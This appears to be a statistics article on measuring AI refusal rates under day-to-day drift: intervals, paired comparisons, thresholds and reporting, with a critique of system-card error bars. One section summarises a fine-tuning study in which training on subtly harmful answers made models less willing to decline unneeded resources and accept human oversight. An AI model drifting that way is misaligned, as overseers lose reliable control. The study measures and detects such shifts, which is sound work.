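Symmetric intervals work badly near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model receives 1,600 harmful requests a day for five days and complies with 2, 9, 4, 1 and 14 of them. The mean is 6 failures a day, or 0.375%, and the daily counts have a variance of 29.5. Binomial sampling would give a variance of about 6, so the dispersion, the observed variance divided by the binomial variance, is 4.9.

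The ordinary confidence interval for the mean failure rate is 0.375% ± 0.42 points, which begins below zero. Calculating on the logarithmic scale avoids that. The standard error of the logarithm of the mean is approximately the standard error of the mean divided by the mean itself:

s / (mean × √D) = 5.43 / (6 × √5) = 0.405

Multiplying by 2.78 gives 1.12. Since e^1.12 is about 3.08, the interval runs from 0.375%/3.08 to 0.375% × 3.08, or 0.12% to 1.15%. If all 30 failures were independent, an exact Poisson interval would run from 0.25% to 0.54%. Drift therefore roughly doubles the upper limit, which is usually the limit that matters for safety.

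For a refusal rate near 100%, the evaluator can count the non-refusals in the same way and subtract the limits from 100%.

The logarithmic method doesn't work when there are no failures. For 8,000 independent responses without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/8,000, or 0.04%. But dispersion can't be estimated from five counts of zero. If the evaluator borrows the dispersion figure of 4.9 from a similar test, the 8,000 responses are equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 0.18%.

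### The beta-binomial model

Predicting the number of failures on a new day requires a model of how the failure probability varies from day to day. In the beta-binomial model, each day's probability is drawn from a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can be lopsided. Given that probability, the day's count is binomial. Responses from the same day are therefore correlated, and their correlation ρ multiplies the binomial variance by 1 + (n−1)ρ, as in the test for overdispersion.

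In the example, a dispersion of 4.9 corresponds to ρ = 0.0025. If we treat these estimates as exact, the model predicts between 0 and about 20 failures on a new day. A day with no failures has a probability of about 9%, so the lower limit is zero. Binomial sampling alone would predict 2 to 11 failures, a range that excludes two of the five observed days.

The range of 0 to 20 is too narrow because the estimates aren't exact. Menssen and Rathjens (2024) use simulation to correct for this in *Prediction intervals for overdispersed binomial endpoints and their application*. Their example is from toxicology, where researchers use earlier control groups to predict how many untreated animals will develop a tumour in the next study. Each earlier control group corresponds to an earlier test day.

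The method fits the model to the real history, then uses the fitted model to simulate thousands of histories of the same size, each with one further group. It calculates an interval from each simulated history and adjusts the multipliers until the further group falls below the lower limit in 2.5% of cases and above the upper limit in another 2.5%. The lower and upper multipliers can differ, so the interval need not be symmetric. *Package {predint}*, the manual for the free software, also describes an option that adjusts both limits together, but this gives a symmetric interval, which is a poor choice for rare failures.

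Calibration also matters because, in the beta-binomial formula that Menssen and Rathjens start from, the term for the error of the historical mean does not shrink as more groups are added. Without calibration, intervals from a long history with strong overdispersion would be up to about 40% too wide.

In the simulations, the calibrated intervals had close to 95% coverage with only five earlier groups of 18,000 cells each. With 50 animals per group, reaching that coverage took about ten groups. A run of 1,600 responses with six failures is closer to the animal studies, because the number of failures limits how precisely we can measure a day's rate. Ten days would therefore be a sensible minimum for rare failures.

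The common shortcuts did worse. Coverage fell to about 85% for the mean ± 2 standard deviations in some settings with few groups or lopsided data, and to less than 20% in the worst case for limits based on binomial sampling. In real data from ten past mouse studies, between 10 and 21 of 50 animals died early in each study. The binomial limits of 8 to 20 excluded the highest count, while the calibrated beta-binomial limits of 7 to 22 included all ten studies.

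The model is less suitable when a fixed prompt set produces very stable rates. Menssen and Rathjens do not allow the estimated dispersion to fall below 1, because a lower value would imply that one animal's tumour protects the others, which is biologically implausible. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) similarly sets the correlation to almost zero for a data set that varied less than the binomial model allows. But a dispersion below 1 is normal in a safety test with fixed prompts. The 400-prompt example has a sampling variance of 0.21 squared points instead of the binomial 1.0, so its dispersion without drift would be about 0.21. A floor of 1 would make the interval more than twice as wide as necessary. The t interval from the daily rates is better here, provided the rates are well away from 0% and 100%.

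For several routes with rare failures, the evaluator needs a logistic mixed model with effects for both route and day. Menssen and Rathjens tested a Bayesian version with one random effect. Its coverage was mostly close to 95% or somewhat above, and they consider it promising for designs with more levels. With only three routes, however, the interval's width will still depend largely on the assumptions about how much routes are likely to differ.

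### Resampling whole days

Bootstrapping doesn't require choosing a distribution. The evaluator draws D days at random from the D observed days, with replacement, and calculates their mean. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the means is the confidence interval. Each draw must include all of a day's responses. If the evaluator resamples individual responses instead, responses from different days are mixed together, which averages out the drift and shrinks the interval back to roughly the binomial one.

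The bootstrap interval is too narrow when there are only a few days of data. For route B, it is about ±1.9 points for the long-run mean, compared with ±3.0 from the t distribution. With five normally distributed daily rates, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contains the true mean only about 85% of the time. More resamples don't help, because they all draw from the same five days. Resampling also can't produce a daily rate outside the observed range, which is a serious weakness when predicting a new day.

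The unit of resampling determines what the interval covers. When Zhu and Zhang compared rankings on two days, they resampled the five test windows within each day 10,000 times. The interval for the extra disagreement between days ran from −3 to +4 points. It describes those two days, and Zhu and Zhang accept that two days can't rule out a more stable day. In their five-day replication, same-day agreement varied from 78.0% to 82.5%. Resampling whole days in the original study would have been useless because two days allow only three combinations (both days, the first twice or the second twice).

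### Data from a single day

One day's rate contains no information about drift. A result of 83% could come from a model that drifts by 5 points a day or from one that never drifts.

Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated coding tasks. If an evaluator runs each task only once, an interval that is valid for every possible set of tasks must stay wide, even when every task would give the same outcome each time. The evaluator can't tell from single runs whether outcomes vary, so the interval has to allow for both cases.

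The evaluator can still calculate how far a repeat might differ for several assumed amounts of drift. Both runs have a day effect and sampling error, so the range is

rate ± 2.77 × √(σ²day + v/n)

The table applies this to route B's first day, when the rate was 83%, using a sampling variance of 0.21 squared points.

| Assumed daily standard deviation (points) | Range for a repeat on another day |
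| --- | --- |
| 0 | 83 ± 1.3 |
| 1 | 83 ± 3.0 |
| 2 | 83 ± 5.7 |
| 3 | 83 ± 8.4 |
| 5 | 83 ± 13.9 |

When chemists lack this figure, they routinely take it from collaborative trials, in which many laboratories test the same materials. According to *Summarising the precision statistics from collaborative trials* (2022), the standard deviations from these trials are good estimates of the uncertainty to expect in any proficient laboratory. A separate standard, ISO 21748, covers how to evaluate uncertainty from such figures. Each trial costs £50,000 to £100,000.

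Nobody has run an equivalent trial for safety rates. The rough published estimate of drift, 1.0 to 1.8 points, would give an interval between ±3.0 and ±5.1 points, but it comes from other models and prompts and is also consistent with no drift. Of the four later rates on route B, two fall outside the ±3.0 interval and one falls outside the ±5.1 interval. An evaluator with one day of data should therefore publish the whole table, or at least two rows of it, and state that the drift is an assumption.

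Working backwards from a decision can also help. If the decision depends on whether a repeat could fall below 75%, the range reaches that rate only when the daily standard deviation is about 2.8 points or more. Whether drift that large is plausible for this route is easier to discuss than which single value to choose for the standard deviation.

### Trends and step changes

All these intervals assume that the new day comes from the same distribution as the old ones. ISO's guide to using accuracy data (1994) includes methods for checking whether a laboratory's results are stable over time. The equivalent check here is to plot the daily rates in order, which should be done before any calculation.

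Suppose a refusal rate falls by exactly half a point a day for ten days, from 82.25% to 77.75%. The mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the formula gives an interval of 76.4% to 83.6% for a new day. If the decline continues at the same pace, that interval will contain the rates on days 11 and 12 but miss every later one. The confidence interval for the mean, 80% ± 1.1 points, already excludes the rates on the last three days of the test. Fitting a line and extending it would centre the prediction better only if the decline continues at the same pace, which ten days of data can't establish.

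If a step occurs during the test, the interval should use only the days after it, as explained earlier. With only four of ten days remaining, the half-width rises from 2.4 to 3.6 times the standard deviation. A step after the last test day is worse, because the test data can't show it and the interval becomes out of date.

Correlation between neighbouring days can make the interval too narrow even when the plotted rates look steady. With five consecutive days, and a correlation that is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the observed variance is on average 31% too low and the mean is less certain than the formula assumes. Together, these errors make the interval about a quarter too narrow for a repeat several weeks later.

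Widening the interval until it covers the observed changes is sometimes wrong. Menssen and Rathjens advise care when the extra spread comes from causes that researchers can control, such as staff handling the animals differently. In a safety test, the equivalent is a change in the evaluator's own code or settings, which the evaluator should fix before repeating the affected runs. But days with recurring faults at the provider stay in the calculation.

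## Comparing results and reporting them

The variance components that set the width of a reproducibility interval also determine how far apart two results must be to indicate a real difference. An evaluator who accounts only for sampling error will often report a change in a model that hasn't changed.

### How drift creates false differences

Suppose someone runs the same test on an unchanged model on two days. Each run has a sampling standard error of 1 point, and the underlying rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 points. An evaluator who ignores the drift would calculate the standard error of the difference between the runs as √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 points, and would count any difference above 1.96 standard errors, or 2.77 points, as significant at the 5% level.

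In fact each run has a variance of 3² + 1² = 10, so the difference has a variance of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.47 points. The cut-off of 2.77 points is only 0.62 of these standard deviations from zero, and a normally distributed difference falls beyond it 54% of the time. If k is the daily standard deviation divided by the sampling error, the general formula for the probability of a false difference is

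2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√(1 + k²))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Some readers use a stricter rule, which requires that the error bars don't overlap. If both bars are ±1.96 points, the results must differ by more than 3.92 points. This rule is very cautious when there is no drift, but it fails badly when there is.

| Daily standard deviation (points) | "Significant" difference | Error bars don't overlap |
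| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 2 | 38% | 22% |
| 3 | 54% | 38% |
| 5 | 70% | 59% |

Collecting more responses makes the problem worse, as in the earlier comparison of two system prompts. With four times as many responses per run, the 54% rises to about 75%. A correct test of two single runs would require a difference of 8.8 points (1.96 × 4.47), so two runs on two days can reveal only large changes.

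### Pairing runs by day

If two models answer the same prompts on the same day through the same route, any drift they share cancels out of the difference between them. Drift that affects only one of them remains. For models A and B, the variance of one day's difference is

σ²A + σ²B − 2ρσAσB + vA/n + vB/n

where σA and σB are the daily standard deviations, ρ is the correlation between the two models' day effects, and the last two terms are the sampling variances. The table uses the same values as before, 3 points of drift and 1 point of sampling error for each model.

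| Correlation of day effects | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | False differences if the evaluator ignores drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.5 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5% |

Comparisons between two system prompts on one model are near the bottom of this table, and comparisons between models from different companies may be near the top. Even at a correlation of 0.9, false differences occur at three times the nominal rate, so paired comparisons still need testing on several days.

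The prompts must match too. In the 400-prompt example, separate random sets would add about 2.6 points of error to the difference.

The right analysis computes one difference per day and treats those differences as the data. The three-route example illustrates this, since the arithmetic is the same for routes as for models. Route A's refusal rate exceeded route B's by 5, 2, 2, 5 and 1 points on the five days. The mean difference is 3 points and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the standard error is 1.87/√5 = 0.84 points. With five days, the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points (p = 0.023).

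Without pairing, the same ten rates give a standard error of 2.1 points and p = 0.20. The day effects of the two routes have a correlation of 0.97, which an unpaired analysis ignores.

The opposite mistake is to pool the 8,000 responses from each route, which gives a binomial standard error of 0.6 points for the difference and a p-value of about one in a million. That calculation assumes that the gap between the routes is the same every day, but it ranged from 1 to 5 points. A paired comparison on a single day has the same weakness, because it can show that one model refused more often that day but not that it usually does.

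### Pass/fail thresholds

Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse at least 75% of the requests in a prompt set. The rule should specify whether the minimum applies to the long-run average or to any single day. The evaluator compares 75% with the lower limit of the confidence interval for the mean if the rule covers the long-run average, or with the lower limit of the prediction interval if it covers a single day.

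The requirement is a minimum, so a one-sided 95% limit is enough. With five days of data, this limit uses t = 2.13 instead of the two-sided value of 2.78. Route B's mean of 80% has a lower confidence limit of 77.7% and a lower prediction limit of 74.3%. Route B therefore meets the requirement for the average but not for a single day.

Proving that a model violates the rule requires an upper limit below 75%. If the threshold lies between the two limits, the data are inconclusive, and the remedy is to test on more days.

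A single run near the threshold decides very little. With the drift and sampling error assumed above, the chance that the measured rate reaches 75% depends on the true long-run rate as follows:

| True long-run rate | One run reaches 75% | Average of ten days reaches 75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 74% | 38% | 16% |
| 76% | 62% | 84% |
| 78% | 83% | 99.9% |

Adding the binomial margin helps less than it seems to, because the margin doesn't account for drift. If a model passes only when the lower 95% limit from one run exceeds 75%, a model with a true rate of exactly 75% should pass 5% of the time, but with drift it passes 30% of the time. Developers can also improve their chances by repeating the test. If a model's true refusal rate is 74%, there is a 76% chance that at least one of three runs on different days reaches 75%. The rule should fix the number of days in advance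 and count the results from all of them.

Noise can also make a threshold impossible to meet, as with the 99% next-day agreement that Zhu and Zhang required. In an earlier campaign, they required a median rank correlation of 0.90 between repeated rankings within one session and got 0.40. More data would not have helped, because the candidates' scores differed by far less than the noise. In simulations, a design with 748,000 calls failed the test all 500 times.

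### Telling a lasting change from an ordinary bad day

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) deals with the related problem of showing that a modified model behaves differently from the original. The paper uses "drift" to mean a change caused by modifying the model, not day-to-day variation, but much of its method also applies here.

The test has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model declines resources that its task doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests from HarmBench. A separate model with fixed instructions classifies every reply as aligned or not. Kaplan compares versions of a model prompt by prompt and calculates intervals by resampling whole questions, treating the six wordings of each as one cluster.

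To check the error bars, Kaplan had each version answer everything twice. This null test compares each version with itself, so the true difference is zero. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance.

To check that the test can detect real changes of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning on, Qwen gave aligned answers about self-interest 12 percentage points less often after training on only harmful answers than after training on only correct ones.

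If both samples in the null test come from one session, the test can't reveal variation between server instances, which matters for hosted models. Kaplan also ran the unmodified model in every session as a control, and its results varied by up to about 3 points between instances. He warns against treating differences of that size as real when the two versions ran on different instances. The evidence for this variation is thin, because the intervals excluded zero only when he counted replies that took no position. For a model behind an API, the null test should therefore compare different days within a period when nothing is known to have changed.

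Kaplan also states the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% detection rate). For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points, so a prompt set of that size could easily miss a 10-point fall in refusals.

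The same formula works for drift if the standard error includes day-to-day variation. With the values used above, the smallest detectable change is about 12.5 points with one test day before a suspected change and one after it. With ten days on each side, it is about 4 points, or slightly more because the daily variation is itself an estimate.

Differences between rare failure rates are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that telling a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. If the rate also varied between days with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, an evaluator who tested on one day before and one day after could not reliably detect a change smaller than 1.2 points, however many replies they collected.

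When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports how large a change the test could have missed. This equivalence bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference, and it applies only to the settings tested. After Qwen was trained on 75% harmful answers, its self-interest result with reasoning on stayed within ±3 points of the result for the version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning off, the same weights gave aligned answers 30 points less often than the comparison version.

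For routine monitoring, evaluators can calculate a prediction interval from a baseline of several days and treat a new rate outside it as an alarm. An alarm alone doesn't establish that the model has changed, because with a 95% interval and a weekly test, an unchanged model will trigger two or three a year on average. After an alarm, the evaluator should test on more days and judge the change from those days alone, since the rate that triggered the alarm was unusually low partly by chance.

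Kaplan's results show the same effect. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, self-interest fell by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for the two kinds that had changed most, and on these self-interest fell by 12 points.

Suppose route B gives 71% on a new day, below its interval of 72.6% to 87.4%, and three later days average 73%. A three-day average should stay within 5 points of the old mean of 80%, and this one is 7 points below it, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the drop. If the three days average 79% instead, the 71% was due to either chance or a temporary fault. Spacing the follow-up days over two weeks helps distinguish a lasting change from a fault the provider fixes in a few days.

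As a control, the evaluator can also run an open model on their own hardware through the same code and judge on each test day. If its rate changes too, the cause is probably in the evaluator's own system.

Monitoring only the overall rate can miss a change confined to one category. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score stayed the same even though the self-interest and oversight scores changed. But monitoring many categories makes false alarms more likely. With 16 independent categories and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%, so follow-up tests become even more important.

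### What to report

| Item | What it allows a reader to do |
| --- | --- |
| Overall rate and every daily rate | Look for trends and steps, and calculate other intervals |
| Numbers of prompts and responses | Work out the sampling error |
| Number of days, with dates | See whether the interval can include drift, and match a jump to a known update |
| Routes, with a rate for each | Repeat the test through the same route |
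| Model version, system prompt and settings | Make the same requests |
| Variance from sampling, days and routes, separately | Predict the result of a larger or smaller run |
| Interval and the kind of repeat it covers | Judge whether a new result is surprising |
| Judge version, instructions and scoring date | Rule out a change of judge |
| Failed and blocked requests | Check how much they could move the rate |

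The settings should include whether the model reasons before answering, which made a large difference in Kaplan's tests. According to Zhu and Zhang, existing checklists for AI papers include version numbers and settings but not a measurement of how much the instrument varies. The daily rates are the most valuable addition because they take one line and readers can calculate most of the rest from them.

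In an abstract, the result for route B could read:

> The model refused 80% of the time on 400 harmful prompts sent through route B over five days in October 2026. A repeat on another day should give between 73% and 87%.

The full statement, with invented dates and an invented judge, would be:

The model refused in 80% of 8,000 responses collected through route B: four responses to each of 400 harmful prompts on each of 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 October 2026. The daily rates were 83%, 78%, 81%, 81% and 77%. The standard deviation was 2.4 points between days and 0.5 points from sampling. A new run of the same size through route B on another day should give a rate between 72.6% and 87.4% (95% prediction interval). This interval does not apply to other routes, new prompts or another judge. Judge J, version 1.2, labelled all responses in one session on 15 October.

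The usual format would reduce all this to "80% ± 0.9%".

### Error bars in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a harmless response rate for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. This rate is the share of responses that did not help with the harm, including refusals and safe redirections. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the API without a system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08%) on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

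The account of these tests doesn't define the ± or give the number of prompts, the test dates or the number of repeat runs. It refers readers to the previous card for most of the method, and that card refers to the one before it.

If the ± is a 95% binomial margin, Fable 5.1's API result corresponds to about 3,600 responses, and the older Fable 5's result in the same table, 96.94% (± 0.21%), corresponds to about 26,000. Anthropic may have used fewer responses for the new model or calculated the margin differently, and these figures don't show which.

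Anthropic discloses more about routes, with separate columns for the API and claude.ai. According to the card, the claude.ai tests used a near-final system prompt, and both sets of tests left out the extra safeguards that users encounter. The comparison therefore mostly shows the effect of the system prompt. Anthropic gives no separate rates for cloud platforms that sell the same model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, has the same table. Most figures for older models match the September ones to the hundredth of a point, which suggests that Anthropic reused stored results instead of running those models again. If so, Anthropic tested the new model and the older ones on different days. But Fable 5's rate on claude.ai rose from 98.51% (± 0.14%) in July, the lowest in its column, to 99.54% (± 0.07%) in September, the highest.

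Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to "routine evaluation updates", so this jump isn't a measure of daily drift. The error bars don't cover changes to the test, and here such a change moved the rate by more than seven times the July margin.

In the table, Fable 5.1's API rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's, more than twice their combined margin of 0.75 points. If the margins are 95% limits and the models ran on different days, a daily standard deviation of about 0.5 points would make the difference statistically insignificant. The difference is probably still real, because Anthropic traced most of it to requests about illegal drugs and describes a specific pattern in those responses.

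Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) describes the model's election-integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but "within the margin of error". Accounting for day-to-day drift would only widen that margin, which leaves this judgement intact but can overturn claims that a model has improved or become worse.

The September card also reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0% of benign requests through the API, but it gives no margin of error. Readers can't calculate an upper limit on the refusal rate without the number of responses. For one cybersecurity test, Anthropic did standardise on eight runs per model, for "tighter error bars and reproducibility". Adding the dates of those runs would be easy. Other developers' reporting may be better or worse.

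### Is this too expensive for routine tests?

A developer may run dozens of safety tests on every candidate version of a model and need the results the same day. Testing each version on five days would delay the work, and most of the results will only be used inside the company.

Much internal testing doesn't require estimates of variance components. When the weights, software and hardware stay fixed, drift may be too small to matter. Running the old and new versions side by side on one day will usually show whether the new one refuses less often. A fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 60% is also large enough to recognize without these estimates.

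The objection is weaker for published rates, which other people will compare with their own results months later. The evaluator can spread the same number of responses over several days, which mostly adds time rather than computing. That takes a scheduled job and someone to check it for failures. Skipping a pilot can also waste far more calls than it saves, as Zhu and Zhang found.

For routine tests, the minimum is to collect one response per prompt on each of three days and report the three rates, dates, route, settings and judge version. Three days are too few to estimate drift for one test, but an organisation that runs many tests can pool their results. Twenty tests on three days each give 40 degrees of freedom, enough to put the true daily standard deviation between about 18% below and 28% above the estimate. Pooling works only if the tests have similar rates and drift by similar amounts.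 The tests should also run on different dates, because tests run on the same three days share the same day effects.

If testing on even three days is impossible, the report can still give the date and route and warn that the interval leaves out day-to-day drift. For a run like those in the three-route example, the warning could read, "This interval covers sampling error only; if the rate varies between days with a standard deviation of 2 points, a repeat could differ by up to about 6 points."
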